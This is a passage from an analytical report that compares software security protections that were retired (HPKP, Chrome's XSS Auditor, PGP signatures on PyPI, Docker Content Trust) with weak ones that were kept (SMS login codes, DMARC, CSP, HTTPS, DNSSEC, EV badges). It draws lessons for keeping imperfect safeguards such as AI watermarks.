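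In June 2022 the IETF published an experimental specification for the Expect-CT header, and a month later the Chrome engineer Emily Stark (2022) proposed dropping it in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*. By then Chrome required Certificate Transparency of every public website, so the header no longer had security value. About 6% of requests still carried it, probably because a small number of large providers sent it. No other browser had ever supported it, and Stark scheduled its removal for Chrome 107.

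Pinning itself survived in a much smaller form. Chrome had long shipped with a built-in list of pinned keys, which in 2017 covered ten organizations and sites, including Google, Facebook and Tor. Neither sites nor attackers could add to the list by sending a header. As Stark explained in *Changes to Chromium’s public key pinning implementation* (2022), Chrome stops enforcing the list 10 weeks after its last update instead of blocking the sites. Chrome can also send out corrections without waiting for a new browser version. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, was still updating the pins in August 2025, and Firefox kept its own built-in list too.

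### Chrome's XSS Auditor

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is an attack that runs a malicious script inside a page the victim trusts. In the "reflected" kind, the attacker puts the script in a link. When the victim opens the link, a vulnerable site copies part of it into the page it sends back, as a search page might repeat the search terms, and the script runs with access to the victim's account.

Chrome's XSS Auditor, introduced in 2010, looked for this pattern. The Chromium Projects' *XSS Auditor* describes how the Auditor compared the scripts in a page with the request that had fetched it, as Chrome read the page. If the same script appeared in both, the Auditor disabled that script or blocked the whole page. Site owners did not have to do anything, though they could switch it off or choose its mode.

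Low adoption was therefore never the problem. *Intent to Ship* (West, 2016) reports that about 94.5% of page views in a test version of Chrome kept the default setting, though it cautions that these early figures were unrepresentative. But the Auditor rarely intervened. In another test version, it filtered out a script on about 0.0003% of page views (3 in a million), and those included innocent matches as well as attacks.

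#### Bypasses

When the Chrome team launched the XSS Auditor, it knew of "a few ways to bypass the filter" but judged that the filter provided enough benefit anyway, according to the launch announcement quoted in Invicti's *Goodbye XSS Auditor* (2019). Invicti, which sells web security tools, agrees that the filter helped protect many users against less dedicated attackers. People now make the same argument for AI watermarks.

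People kept finding ways around Chrome's XSS Auditor for nine years. *Chrome switching the XSSAuditor to filter mode re-enables old attack*, by the Mozilla security engineer Frederik Braun, explains one of the simplest. The Auditor checked each part of a request separately, so if a page copied two parts into its output, an attacker could split a script between them. The Auditor also did nothing against scripts stored in a site's database or injected by the site's own code.

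In 2018 Google's Eduardo Vela Nava reported that his team had spent three months collecting every internal XSS bug that triggered the XSS Auditor and had found a bypass for each one. He said, "We haven't found any evidence the XSSAuditor stops any XSS" (quoted in Security Boulevard, *Google plans to remove XSS Auditor used for detecting XSS vulnerabilities*, 2019).

That survey shows that experts could have bypassed the Auditor in every case, but not that all attackers did. But attackers can test their links against a filter before sending them, and text/plain's *An Update on the Edge XSS Filter*, by the Microsoft engineer Eric Lawrence, notes that a known bypass stayed usable until the next browser release, weeks or months later.

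Vela Nava's other, more damaging complaint was that Google's security staff had trouble explaining to developers why they should fix a flaw when the browser reported that it had stopped the attack. The weak layer was discouraging repairs that would have solved the problem for users of every browser. Ordinary users get false assurance when they misread a browser's padlock, but here it affected professionals.

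#### How the filter created new flaws

The Auditor checked only whether the same text appeared in both the request and the page, so it couldn't distinguish a script injected by an attacker from one that was already part of the page. Attackers found a way to exploit this in each of its two modes.

When the Auditor disabled single scripts, an attacker could choose which of a site's own scripts to switch off. In Braun's example, a page loads a security library and then runs code that relies on it. The attacker opens the page through a link that contains the library's script tag. The Auditor treats the tag as an injected script and disables it, and the rest of the page runs without the library's protection. This works even if the site has no XSS flaw.

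To prevent that, Chrome 57 started blocking the whole page by default, which let attackers read secrets from pages they had no right to see. Suppose a page's script contains a user's five-digit code. The attacker loads the page invisibly many times, each time with a link containing a guess at the script's opening text, and watches for signs that the browser blocked the page. In Invicti's simplified version, a correct partial guess also triggers the block, so the attacker can find the code one digit at a time. This takes at most 50 guesses, while trying every possible code could take 100,000.

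Chrome went back to disabling single scripts in 2019, which reopened the older hole. That July, in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, the Chrome engineer Thomas Sepez (2019) proposed removing the Auditor. Sepez's reasons included the bypasses, legitimate sites that the Auditor broke, and information leaks that had proved hard to fix. Chrome disabled the Auditor three weeks later and deleted it in version 78.

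#### Objections and successors

Mike West, a Chrome engineer, opposed removing the Auditor in 2016, when some of Google's security staff already wanted to. Three years later he approved Sepez's proposal, giving the leaks as the reason and writing, "I wish we could have made this work". Removal left a gap. The usual successor is Content Security Policy, a header that a site uses to tell browsers which scripts they may run. It is much stronger than the Auditor when a site configures it well, but it doesn't protect visitors to sites that never set it up, and those are often the sites with XSS flaws. Google was also developing Trusted Types, which makes browsers reject unchecked text in places where it could run as code. A developer on that project told Hacker News readers that it wasn't a replacement for the Auditor, because it addresses other kinds of XSS.

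Other browser makers also removed their filters, giving more weight to upkeep. Microsoft had shipped a similar filter since 2008. In April 2018, an overhaul of how its Edge browser fetched pages accidentally made the filter check the wrong page loads, and many bug reports followed. While working on a fix, Lawrence writes, the team concluded that the filter had long been more trouble than it was worth, and removed it that autumn. Apple's WebKit, the engine inside Safari, kept its version until 2021. Fulgham (2021), in *Intent to Remove*, called it a great idea in its day whose maintenance burden "far outweighs the small (perhaps nonexistent) benefit it provides".

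### PGP signatures on PyPI

Most Python programmers download other people's code from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site. For many years, authors could upload a PGP signature with each file. PGP is a decades-old system that signs files with a private key, much as model signing does, but the downloader has to find the author's matching public key and decide whether to trust it.

PyPI's administrators had long doubted the value of PGP signatures and had already removed them from the site's web pages, while still accepting and serving them in case somebody's system used them. When they examined the uploads in May 2023, they found about 50,000 signatures over three years, from 1,069 keys (Stufft, *Removing PGP from PyPI*). About 30% of the keys weren't on any major public key server, and nearly half of the rest had expired or had no valid link to an identity. Only 36% of the keys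 could support a meaningful check. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

Any new PyPI feature that affected file storage had to take the signatures into account. Stufft, a PyPI administrator, did not claim that the signatures had harmed anyone, but judged that this small burden was no longer justified. PyPI began to ignore new signatures and left the old ones available for the time being.

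The decision met resistance in the Python forum discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* (GPG is the most common PGP program). Someone involved in OpenStack, a large cloud-computing project, said the administrators had partly caused the low use themselves, because they had talked of dropping the feature for so long that OpenStack had decided to publish its signatures on a separate site. The share of uploads with signatures fell from about 4% in 2016 to 0.3% by 2023, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. A participant who had gathered the 2016 figure replied that nobody seriously working on PyPI's security in the past decade had seen PGP as part of the solution.

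Another objector thought the number of signers was irrelevant. People who had confirmed an author's key could verify that author's packages, and they lost this ability because most other people used PGP badly. The objector wanted PyPI to support another signing method before dropping PGP. Authors could still publish signatures elsewhere, as OpenStack did, so users mostly lost convenience. But PyPI offered no replacement until it began accepting attestations in November 2024, about 18 months after dropping PGP.

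#### What attestations do differently

An attestation is also a signed statement about a file, but the author doesn't have to keep a key. Many projects publish releases through an automated build on a service such as GitHub. When the build runs, GitHub confirms which project and build instructions it belongs to. Sigstore, a free public signing service, then issues a certificate that expires within minutes and ties a new key to that project and its instructions. The build signs the file and discards the key, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log.

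Attestations deal with the faults that Stufft found. The certificate comes with the signature, so nobody has to search key servers, and nobody stores a key that could expire. PyPI checks each attestation on upload and rejects any that doesn't match the project's registered publisher, so broken ones don't reach users. Authors who use the standard GitHub publishing tool get attestations automatically.

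Unlike a PGP signature, a valid attestation shows which code repository and build process produced a file, so an attacker who takes over the repository can produce valid attestations for malicious code. Users also have to trust GitHub and Sigstore. One participant in the 2023 discussion had valued PGP because it let people verify a publisher without relying on a third party. Attestations lack that independence but are much more widely used. When PyPI introduced them, Python's standard installer, pip, didn't check them, so users needed a separate tool to verify downloads themselves.

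### Docker Content Trust

Docker popularized containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. Developers download these packages, called images, from registries such as Docker Hub, usually by a label such as "latest" that the publisher can move between versions. Docker Content Trust, introduced in 2015, let publishers sign the labels. Users who switched it on could ensure that every image they downloaded by label was one the publisher had signed. A separate server running software called Notary stored the signatures.

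Docker left the feature off by default, and ordinary downloads never contacted the Notary server. When Docker (2025) announced in July 2025 that it would retire the feature, fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads used it. That figure partly reflects the default, since few people turn on a check they have never heard of.

Docker's reasons were mostly practical. The volunteers and companies behind the original Notary code had stopped maintaining it, and newer signing tools had become standard. More urgently, the certificates for signing Docker's own official images would begin to expire on August 8, 2025, and Docker couldn't practically replace them because users' machines stored copies and never refreshed them. Downloads of official images would then start to fail, but only for users who had switched the check on, so Docker told them to switch it off.

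Most users didn't notice the retirement, which hurt the few who had been careful. Docker (2026) concedes in its migration guide that disabling the check is the fastest way to keep downloads working, but that doing so stops the verification of labels. Users can request an image by its digital fingerprint, which guarantees its contents but doesn't prove who published it. Docker also can't create new signatures for other publishers, so anyone relying on another company's signed images has to find out whether that company will adopt a new tool.

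Docker is retiring the service in stages. It switched off signing for two four-hour periods in July 2026 and checking for two more in August, so that anyone still depending on the service would find out while it could still be restored. It interrupted signing first to give publishers the earliest warning, and set the final shutdown for December 8, 2026. Microsoft is taking longer on its Azure cloud registry. It began in March 2025, stopped letting customers turn the feature on for the first time at the end of May 2026, and will remove it on March 31, 2028.

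Docker points users to two replacements. Cosign, part of the Sigstore project, uses short-lived certificates like those behind PyPI's attestations. Developers have also begun to sign AI models with Sigstore. Notation, which Microsoft also recommends, uses more conventional certificates. Both tools store the signature next to the image in the registry, so nobody has to run a separate server. Docker adds that an organization gets the full benefit of signing only if its systems refuse to run unsigned images.

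### Which reasons were enough on their own

The engineers in these cases gave four main reasons for removal: low use, active harm, upkeep and a better replacement. Chrome retired Expect-CT, the fifth case, for a different reason.

| Protection | Low use | Active harm | Upkeep | Replacement at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPKP | Yes, 375 of the top million sites | Lockouts, and a risk of hostile pinning | Minor | Partial: logs reveal bad certificates but don't block them |
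| XSS Auditor | No, on by default | Leaked secrets and disabled scripts | Substantial | Partial: each site must set up its own policy |
| PGP on PyPI | Yes, at most 0.3% of files | None reported | Small | None for about 18 months |
| Docker Content Trust | Yes, under 0.05% of downloads | Failed downloads after certificates expired | Heavy, with unmaintained code | Full, though publishers must sign again |
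| Expect-CT | No, about 6% of requests | Little | Small | Full: the rule became compulsory |

None of these protections was retired only because it was easy to defeat. Chrome turned on the XSS Auditor knowing that attackers could bypass it, and kept it for nine years while researchers published more bypasses. These cases offer no precedent for retiring an AI watermark only because people can remove it.

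Active harm came closest to being enough on its own to retire a protection. The Auditor was the only automatic protection for hundreds of millions of people, yet West stopped defending it once the leaks proved so hard to close. The bypasses still mattered, because they meant Chrome lost little by removing it. Harm counted especially heavily when it affected people who hadn't chosen the protection. Hostile pinning was only a theoretical attack, but it threatened every website, which made it hard to keep HPKP for the few sites that wanted it. The failed Docker downloads affected only people who had opted in, and Docker could offer them a workaround.

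Low use alone was not enough to get a protection retired. Chrome's built-in list of pins covered far fewer sites than HPKP did, but Chrome kept it because those sites had enormous numbers of visitors and the list couldn't lock people out for long. The share of sites or files that use a protection is therefore a poor measure of its value unless it also accounts for how many people each one protects. PyPI comes closest to a removal for low use alone, but even there almost two-thirds of the keys were useless for checking anything.

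Low use makes modest upkeep seem burdensome. Stufft described the burden of supporting PGP as small, but the administrators still didn't think it was worth bearing for something that protected so few downloads. WebKit gave upkeep as its main reason for dropping its XSS filter, along with a wish to match other browsers. Upkeep was reason enough because Fulgham thought the filter's benefit might be zero. Keeping Docker Content Trust would have been a much larger burden because nobody was maintaining its code, and a signing service with unrepaired flaws would eventually endanger the people relying on it.

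Expect-CT was the only protection whose replacement was reason enough to retire it, because the new rule did everything the old header had done and applied to every public site. The other successors were less complete. Content Security Policy is better than the Auditor for sites that adopt it, and Certificate Transparency exposes fraudulent certificates for small sites that would never have used pinning. In both cases, some people lost a protection that the successor didn't restore, which the browser makers accepted because the old protection was doing damage. PyPI's administrators weren't under that pressure and could have kept accepting signatures until attestations were ready, a burden that Stufft himself called small.

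## Which weak protections did software security keep, and did that pay off?

Other weak or little-used protections stayed in service, some for decades, and researchers have measured the results. The benefits of keeping them were clearest for login codes sent by text message and for web encryption. Email authentication and Content Security Policy have spread widely, but many adopters chose settings that block nothing. Engineers still disagree about DNSSEC, which protects the system that turns website names into network addresses.

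### Login codes sent by text message

Many services text a code to a customer's phone and ask for it after the password, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. The method has well-known weaknesses. A fake login page can collect both the password and the code and use them immediately, and a criminal who persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card receives the codes directly.

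Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, reported how well the codes worked anyway. Google asks for extra proof when a sign-in looks suspicious, and it worked with two universities for a year to measure how many hijacking attempts each kind of proof stopped.

| Extra proof | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
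| Prompt on the user's own device | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Asking users questions such as where they last signed in also stopped bots, but stopped as little as 10% of phishing attacks. Security keys are small devices that a person plugs in or taps to log in. No user who relied only on them fell victim to targeted phishing.

Text codes let through four times as much bulk phishing as prompts did, but they still stopped nearly all the attacks an ordinary person is likely to face. The targeted attacks came from hackers who charged about $750 per account, and Thomas and Moscicki estimated that one user in a million encountered them. Google could therefore keep the codes for everyone and urge journalists, activists and other likely targets to use security keys.

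Phone checks also lock people out. In one experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when Google challenged them, which is one reason Google didn't demand extra proof at every login. The percentages in the table are seven years old and cover only sign-ins that Google already suspected. Phishing pages that capture the code as the victim types it already existed in 2019. If they have become more common since then, text codes stop less phishing now.

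The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidance for federal agencies, has come close to banning text codes. A 2016 draft called them deprecated and warned that later versions might not allow them, according to Defense Daily's *Latest NIST Digital Authentication Guideline Draft Nixes Some Two-Factor Authentication*. NIST's current *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) still allows them but classifies them as "restricted". No other method had that status when the guidance came out, according to TypingDNA, which sells an alternative. Organizations that use text codes must offer another option and keep a plan for moving to something stronger.

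This is close to demotion. Singapore went further in July 2024, when its financial regulator and its banking association announced that the major retail banks would stop using one-time codes to log in customers who had set up a digital token on their phones.

### Email sender authentication

Email was designed without any check on who sent a message, so anyone could write a bank's address in the "From" line. Engineers later added three protections, including SPF and DKIM. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature to each message.

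SPF and DKIM each leave a gap. SPF checks an address that most mail programs never show, so a forger can pass the check and still display another sender's name. A missing DKIM signature is weak evidence of forgery, because many honest senders don't sign their mail. DMARC, the third protection, closes both gaps. Receivers check that the domain in the visible address matches the one that passed SPF or DKIM, and the domain's owner publishes a policy for mail that fails. The policy can be "none" (deliver it as usual), "quarantine" (treat it as spam) or "reject".

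For years, many popular domains did not use SPF. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) collects earlier scans of popular domains, in which the share publishing an SPF list ranged from about 37% to 54%. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) found that in 2017, 53.8% of popular domains with mail servers used SPF, but only 5.4% used DMARC.

*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) asked email administrators why adoption was slow. They saw the value of the protections but pointed to legitimate mail that failed the checks. A forwarded message fails SPF when it arrives from a server that isn't on the original sender's list, and a mailing list that edits a message breaks its DKIM signature.

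#### What the 2024 rules changed

Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced that Google would require authentication from anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo adopted similar rules, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Google's rules took effect in February 2024, and since November 2025 it has been increasing the penalties, which include rejecting messages. Bulk senders need SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, but the DMARC policy may be "none".

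Unauthenticated mail fell quickly. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports Google's figures from October 2024. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion that year. These figures don't measure fraud. Scammers can set up all three protections for their own domains, so the rules make it harder to impersonate others but don't stop scams sent from the scammers' own addresses.

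DMARC records also became more common. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records on 29.1% of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023 and 52.1% in early 2026. But only 22.9% of the domains had a policy of "quarantine" or "reject".

In *From Matrix to Metrics*, Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026) scanned 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. At the start, 51.2% of the valid DMARC records gave recipients no protection, usually because the policy was "none". Of the 4,069 domains that went from no record to a valid one, 63% started with one that gave no protection.

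Starting with "none" is good practice if the owner also collects reports on which legitimate mail would fail and then tightens the policy. Some owners do this, and during the eight months the share of domains that rejected all forged mail and received reports on it rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. Many others never tighten it. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found in July 2026 that 46.9% of the 458,467 popular domains with a DMARC record enforced it fully, and that this share had fallen by 0.44 percentage points in a month. The most common record, published word for word by 58,064 domains, was a bare "none" with no address for reports. Berezin concluded that the 2024 rules had led domains to publish records but not to enforce them.

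Google, Yahoo and Microsoft got roughly the compliance they asked for. They could probably get more by requiring a stricter policy, but some forwarded and mailing-list messages would then be lost.

### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP), a header that limits which scripts a page can run, is the usual replacement for Chrome's XSS Auditor. A decade ago, it was close to useless in practice. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016) examined the policies of about 1.7 million hosts and found that 99.34% of the hosts got no protection against cross-site scripting.

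Site owners had mostly switched off the protection themselves. About 91% of the distinct policies allowed either scripts written directly into the page, which is where an injected script usually appears, or scripts from any server. The rest relied on lists of approved servers, and about half of those failed too. Some approved servers will return a script containing whatever function name the request supplies, so an attacker can load that script and choose what it does. Of the 15 domains sites most often approved for scripts, 14 hosted something attackers could exploit in this or a similar way.

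Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google proposed a fix in which the server generates a random value, called a nonce, each time it sends a page. The server puts the nonce in the policy and on each of the site's own scripts, and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. An attacker who injects a script can't guess the nonce. A new setting, "strict-dynamic", lets approved scripts load others, so site owners don't have to keep lists of servers.

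The strict form works much better, though far from perfectly. In 2018, outside researchers reported 69 valid cross-site scripting flaws on Google's sensitive domains. Strict policies covered 20 of the affected pages and prevented exploitation on 12 of them. These flaws had already got past Google's other defenses, so the 12 directly measure what the strict policies added.

Few other sites have adopted the repair. Web Almanac's *Security*, an annual survey of the web, found some form of CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Most used it for other purposes, such as upgrading insecure connections. Among the policies that restricted scripts, 92% contained the setting that allows scripts written into the page, although browsers ignore that setting when a nonce is present. About 20% used nonces and 10% used "strict-dynamic".

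Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found "strict-dynamic" in only 1.6% of policies in June 2026. It counted all policies, including those that don't restrict scripts, and looked at a different set of sites. By its count, about one popular site in 300 uses the setting.

Report URI sells tools for monitoring these policies, but its explanation for the slow progress is plausible. To remove the unsafe setting, an owner has to find every script the site runs, including those from advertisers and other outside companies, and a mistake breaks the site. Browsers can report violations without blocking anything, which makes the work safer, but someone still has to find the scripts.

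A weak Content Security Policy (CSP) causes visitors almost no trouble, since the page behaves as it would have without one. That gave Google time to design the strict form and let other sites adopt it when they were ready. The main drawback is that an owner can truthfully tell an auditor that the site has a CSP even when the policy is weak.

### Web encryption and Certificate Transparency

HTTPS was in limited use for its first two decades. Site owners had to buy certificates and remember to renew them. Report URI counted HTTPS on 62,043 of the million most popular sites in 2015, and on 658,038 in June 2026, which was 80.3% of the sites that responded. Web Almanac, which counts requests, found that over 98.8% of requests from mobile devices used HTTPS.

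Two changes made HTTPS common. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that opened to the public in 2015, gives away certificates and lets servers renew them automatically. Web Almanac found Let's Encrypt certificates on 52.6% of sites. Chrome, Firefox and Safari also now try HTTPS first and often warn people when a site doesn't offer it. Those warnings would have been hard to justify while certificates were expensive.

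Certificate Transparency, the public record of issued certificates, spread even faster because site owners didn't have to do anything. Chrome required logging for the most expensive class of certificate in 2015 and for all new certificates from the end of April 2018. Apple followed later that year, and Firefox began enforcing it on desktop in 2025. Certificate authorities had to comply because browsers would otherwise have rejected their customers' sites.

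The certificate logs were useful before they were complete. In September 2015, Google learned from them that the certificate authority Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued, and Chrome later stopped trusting all Symantec certificates.

#### The case for some protection most of the time

In 2014, before free certificates, the IETF published a different answer to low adoption. In *Opportunistic Security*, Dukhovni (2014) argued that designers should compare partial protection with no protection, which makes any protection an improvement. Designers had instead treated full protection as normal and anything less as a failure, so their systems either connected with full security or didn't connect at all. Users who couldn't connect switched the security off, and most traffic went unprotected.

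Under opportunistic security, two computers encrypt whenever both can, even if they can't verify each other's identity. This stops eavesdroppers who only listen. An attacker who can alter the traffic can still make it look as though one side doesn't support encryption, but doing this to many people would probably be noticed.

Dukhovni's example is the encryption of email between servers. In 2014, large providers were already reporting that most of this email was encrypted, although a server would send it in plain text whenever encryption failed.

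The argument for opportunistic protection holds only if it never replaces a stricter rule that someone has set, and if software doesn't present the weaker kind of connection as equal to the stronger. Once nearly every computer supports encryption, a protocol can start to require it. Web browsers have moved in that direction with HTTPS.

This reasoning fits encryption better than SPF or DMARC, which exist to separate genuine messages from forged ones. But Dukhovni's rule against overstating security applies to SPF and DMARC too.

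### DNSSEC, the contested case

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into a network address. A researcher reported in 1990 that attackers could plant false answers in it and send people to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, first standardized in 1997, adds digital signatures to the answers. Each level of the system authenticates the one below, from the root through domains such as .com to individual names.

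DNSSEC use is still low after almost three decades. In APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024), the network researcher Geoff Huston reports that 9.4% of the million most popular domain names had valid signatures. Only 3.2% of queries were for signed names, and about a third of users had a DNS service that checked signatures. Huston combined the last two figures to estimate that checking happens about 1% of the time. The most heavily used names, including those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, were unsigned.

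#### The argument for giving up

Huston explained this by who carries the burden and who benefits. With HTTPS, the site and the browser carry the burden and get the protection. With DNSSEC, the burden falls on everybody who runs part of the DNS, and the answers become larger, slower to deliver and easier to break. The browser usually can't tell whether anyone checked the signature, so it has to verify the site through HTTPS anyway. If HTTPS proves that the browser has reached the right site, it matters much less whether DNS gave the right address.

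Dave Taylor, commenting on the article, added that criminals do just as well with or without DNSSEC. In *Against against DNS*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2025) traced the case against DNSSEC back to essays that Thomas Ptacek published in 2007.

#### The argument for persisting

Defenders reply that HTTPS depends on the DNS. Before issuing a certificate, an authority usually checks that the applicant controls the domain, often by looking for a code in its DNS records. An attacker who can forge those records may be able to get a genuine certificate for someone else's site. SPF and DMARC records are in the DNS too. Another commenter, Vladimir, wrote that in some European countries most names are signed, most users' DNS services check the signatures, and "it just works OK".

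A participant in the same thread as Gutmann argued that the older objections have weakened. The DNS root wasn't signed until 2010, and site owners couldn't use DNSSEC to publish their encryption keys until later. Huston considered this the most promising use of DNSSEC but found that it came too late to displace certificate authorities.

In *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?*, Lewis (2024), one of DNSSEC's original designers, accepted the adoption figures but drew a different conclusion, that low adoption reflected flaws in the design. In the 1990s the designers assumed that nobody could safely keep a private key on a networked computer, so operators had to sign every answer in advance, including answers that a name doesn't exist. They also expected individual domains to sign first and the root last. The opposite happened, and by some estimates over 90% of the top of the system is signed but under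 10% of the names below it. Lewis wants engineers to find out why informed operators decline to use DNSSEC and to redesign it accordingly.

Huston, though a critic of DNSSEC, similarly ends by asking what to change so that signing becomes simpler and faster, and he doesn't propose switching it off immediately. Operators still maintain the system, and APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains why they periodically replace the key at the top of it.

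Keeping DNSSEC has so far brought very little benefit to ordinary web browsing. Its defenders' best evidence comes from the DNS records that HTTPS and email rely on, but nobody in this debate measured how many attacks are prevented by signing those records.

### How the survivors compare with the retired protections

The surviving protections may have lasted because they failed harmlessly, could be repaired, and had a gatekeeper, meaning an organization able to require their use. The table compares both groups on these three traits.

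| Protection | Did it fail harmlessly? | Path to repair | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | | | |
| Text-message codes | Mostly, with some lockouts | Prompts and security keys | Each service, for its own users |
| Email authentication | Yes under "none"; strict policies can lose honest mail | DMARC, then tighter policies | Google, Yahoo and Microsoft |
| Content Security Policy | Mostly | Nonces | None for the whole web |
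| HTTPS | No, a lapsed certificate blocks visitors | Free, automatic certificates | Browser makers |
| DNSSEC | No, signing mistakes can make a name unreachable | Redesign proposed | Only in parts of the system |
| **Retired** | | | |
| HPKP | No | Proposed, never adopted | Browser makers |
| XSS Auditor | No | Tried, but each fix opened a hole | Browser makers |
| PGP on PyPI | Yes | None attempted | PyPI |
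| Docker Content Trust | No, for those who had opted in | Impractical | Docker |

Whether software security kept a weak protection depended more on how easily someone could undo the damage it caused than on whether it caused any. PyPI dropped PGP signatures although they did no reported harm, while HTTPS is nearly universal even though an expired certificate still locks out visitors. A site owner can replace an expired certificate in minutes, but a site that lost its pinned keys under HPKP had to wait until its visitors' browsers forgot them. Chrome's developers had no safe setting to fall back on when the XSS Auditor leaked data.

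Having a path to repair better distinguishes the protections that survived from those that were retired. Each survivor had such a path, at least on paper, and no retired protection had one that worked. But a repair is much easier to recognize once it has succeeded. In 2016, a critic could have cited the survey by Weichselbaum and colleagues as proof that CSP could not be fixed.

Most of the retired protections had a gatekeeper too. Chrome ran the XSS Auditor by default for almost everyone, and PyPI could have refused unsigned packages. The power to require a protection was therefore not enough, because a gatekeeper also has to be able to use that power without shutting out large numbers of honest people. In the successful cases, the protection was repaired before it was required. Browser makers could press sites to adopt HTTPS once certificates were free and servers could renew them automatically.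 PyPI could not reasonably demand PGP signatures when most of the keys in use couldn't verify anything.

Gatekeepers help explain how far each surviving protection spread. Browsers enforce HTTPS and Certificate Transparency, and both are used almost everywhere. DMARC spread as far as Google's rule required and then stalled. CSP has no general gatekeeper, and its strict form is rare outside Google. DNSSEC has only partial gatekeepers. Huston (2023) notes in *To DNSSEC or Not to DNSSEC* that generic top-level domains and US federal agencies have to use it, but nobody requires popular websites to.

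The protections that were kept also show that low early use is a poor reason to give up on one. Judging DMARC by its 5.4% share in 2017 would have meant retiring a protection that now covers more than half of popular domains. That lends some support to the HPKP supporter who complained that Chrome's developers had judged pinning too soon. But more time doesn't guarantee wide use, since DNSSEC has had much longer and still covers under a tenth of popular names.

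### How far nine cases can be trusted

Some of these protections may have survived simply because nobody was in a position to retire them. Chrome's developers could delete the XSS Auditor in a single release, but many thousands of organizations run SPF and DNSSEC independently, so nobody can delete those. The survival of a protection without an owner is therefore weak evidence that it was worth keeping.

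The cases are also a skewed sample. They are well documented because they succeeded, failed publicly or started a long argument. Protections that engineers quietly dropped, or that remain in old software without doing anything, leave few records. One more case can weaken the pattern. Extended Validation certificates, which cost more because the issuer checks the company behind a site, failed harmlessly, and browser makers could have favored them. Report URI found that the number of sites using them had fallen by 51%, to 4,186. It contrasts them with protections that spread because a company such as Cloudflare switched them on for its customers.

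Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of three conditions that tend to occur together, particularly when the person filling in the table already knows how each case turned out. "Mostly harmless" is a judgment, and someone with a higher opinion of pinning would fill in its row differently.

Most of the evidence also measures adoption rather than harm prevented. Google did count the hijackings that text codes stopped and the flaws that strict policies kept attackers from exploiting. But the DMARC and DNSSEC figures show only how many domains have a record or a signature, and a DMARC record set to "none" counts the same as one set to "reject".

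## Do weak safeguards make people trust too much?

Adoption figures don't measure how people react to the signs a safeguard displays. A safeguard can work as designed and still do harm if people think it covers more than it does. Browser makers have the best evidence of this. For years they displayed two safety symbols beside the web address, and their researchers measured what happened when the symbols disappeared.

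### Extended Validation badges

An ordinary HTTPS certificate proves only that its holder controls a domain name. To get an Extended Validation (EV) certificate, a site owner paid more and waited days or weeks while the issuer checked which legal company was behind the site. Browsers showed that company's name beside the address. A customer who reached an imitation of a bank's site was supposed to notice that the name was missing.

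In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues at Google tested whether people would act differently without the badge. In January 2019 they hid it from 1% of the people using the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of users. Those without the badge saw only a padlock, which is what they would have seen on a perfect copy of the site with an ordinary certificate.

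People without the badge were no more careful. They submitted forms at a rate of 43.49%, compared with 43.45% for people who saw it, and accepted Chrome's offer to fill in their card details 55.9% of the time, compared with 55.5%. Both groups left pages and downloaded files at about the same rates. Only one of the 20 most visited EV sites had a statistically significant drop in visits, and normal variation in browsing may explain that. The badge made people more likely to open the panel behind it, perhaps because it was large enough to click by accident.

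In a companion survey, 1,242 people in the US and UK looked at a login page for PayPal or HSBC. Some of the pages had the wrong country in the badge, such as Russia. At most 8% of any group noticed, and some of those who noticed still thought the page looked legitimate.

Everyone in the Chrome experiment was on a genuine site, so it can't show how people would behave on a fake one with an odd address, where a missing badge might prompt a closer look. The badge offered almost no protection against perfect imitations, though. It probably didn't create much false assurance either, because people who don't notice a badge can't rely on it.

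Chrome moved the company name into the panel that opens when users click the padlock in version 77, and Firefox planned the same change for version 70. The certificates remained valid and connections were still encrypted, so the change made the safeguard less prominent without retiring it. According to Chromium's explanation, the badge also took up valuable space and could show confusing company names. A researcher had already shown that anyone could get a certificate under a well-known company's name by registering a company with that name in another jurisdiction. The badge could therefore mislead the few people who read it.

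In the Mozilla discussion *Intent to Ship: Move Extended Validation Information out of the URL bar* (2019), Jakob Bohm objected that distrust of positive symbols was no reason to show nothing. He described a customer who mistypes a bank's address, reaches a fraudster's site and sees the same padlock the real bank would have. Peter Gutmann replied that Extended Validation (EV) should work that way in theory, but a decade of data showed it didn't.

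### The padlock

People noticed the browser padlock, but many misunderstood it. It meant only that nobody between the browser and the site could read or alter the traffic. The Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 American Chrome users for *It builds trust with the customers* and found that 89% had misconceptions about the padlock. About half thought it meant they could safely enter data on the site.

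The other 11% chose a secure connection as the padlock's only meaning. This is a strict test, because another 59% also expected a secure connection but thought the padlock meant other things too. The remaining 30% didn't associate it with the connection.

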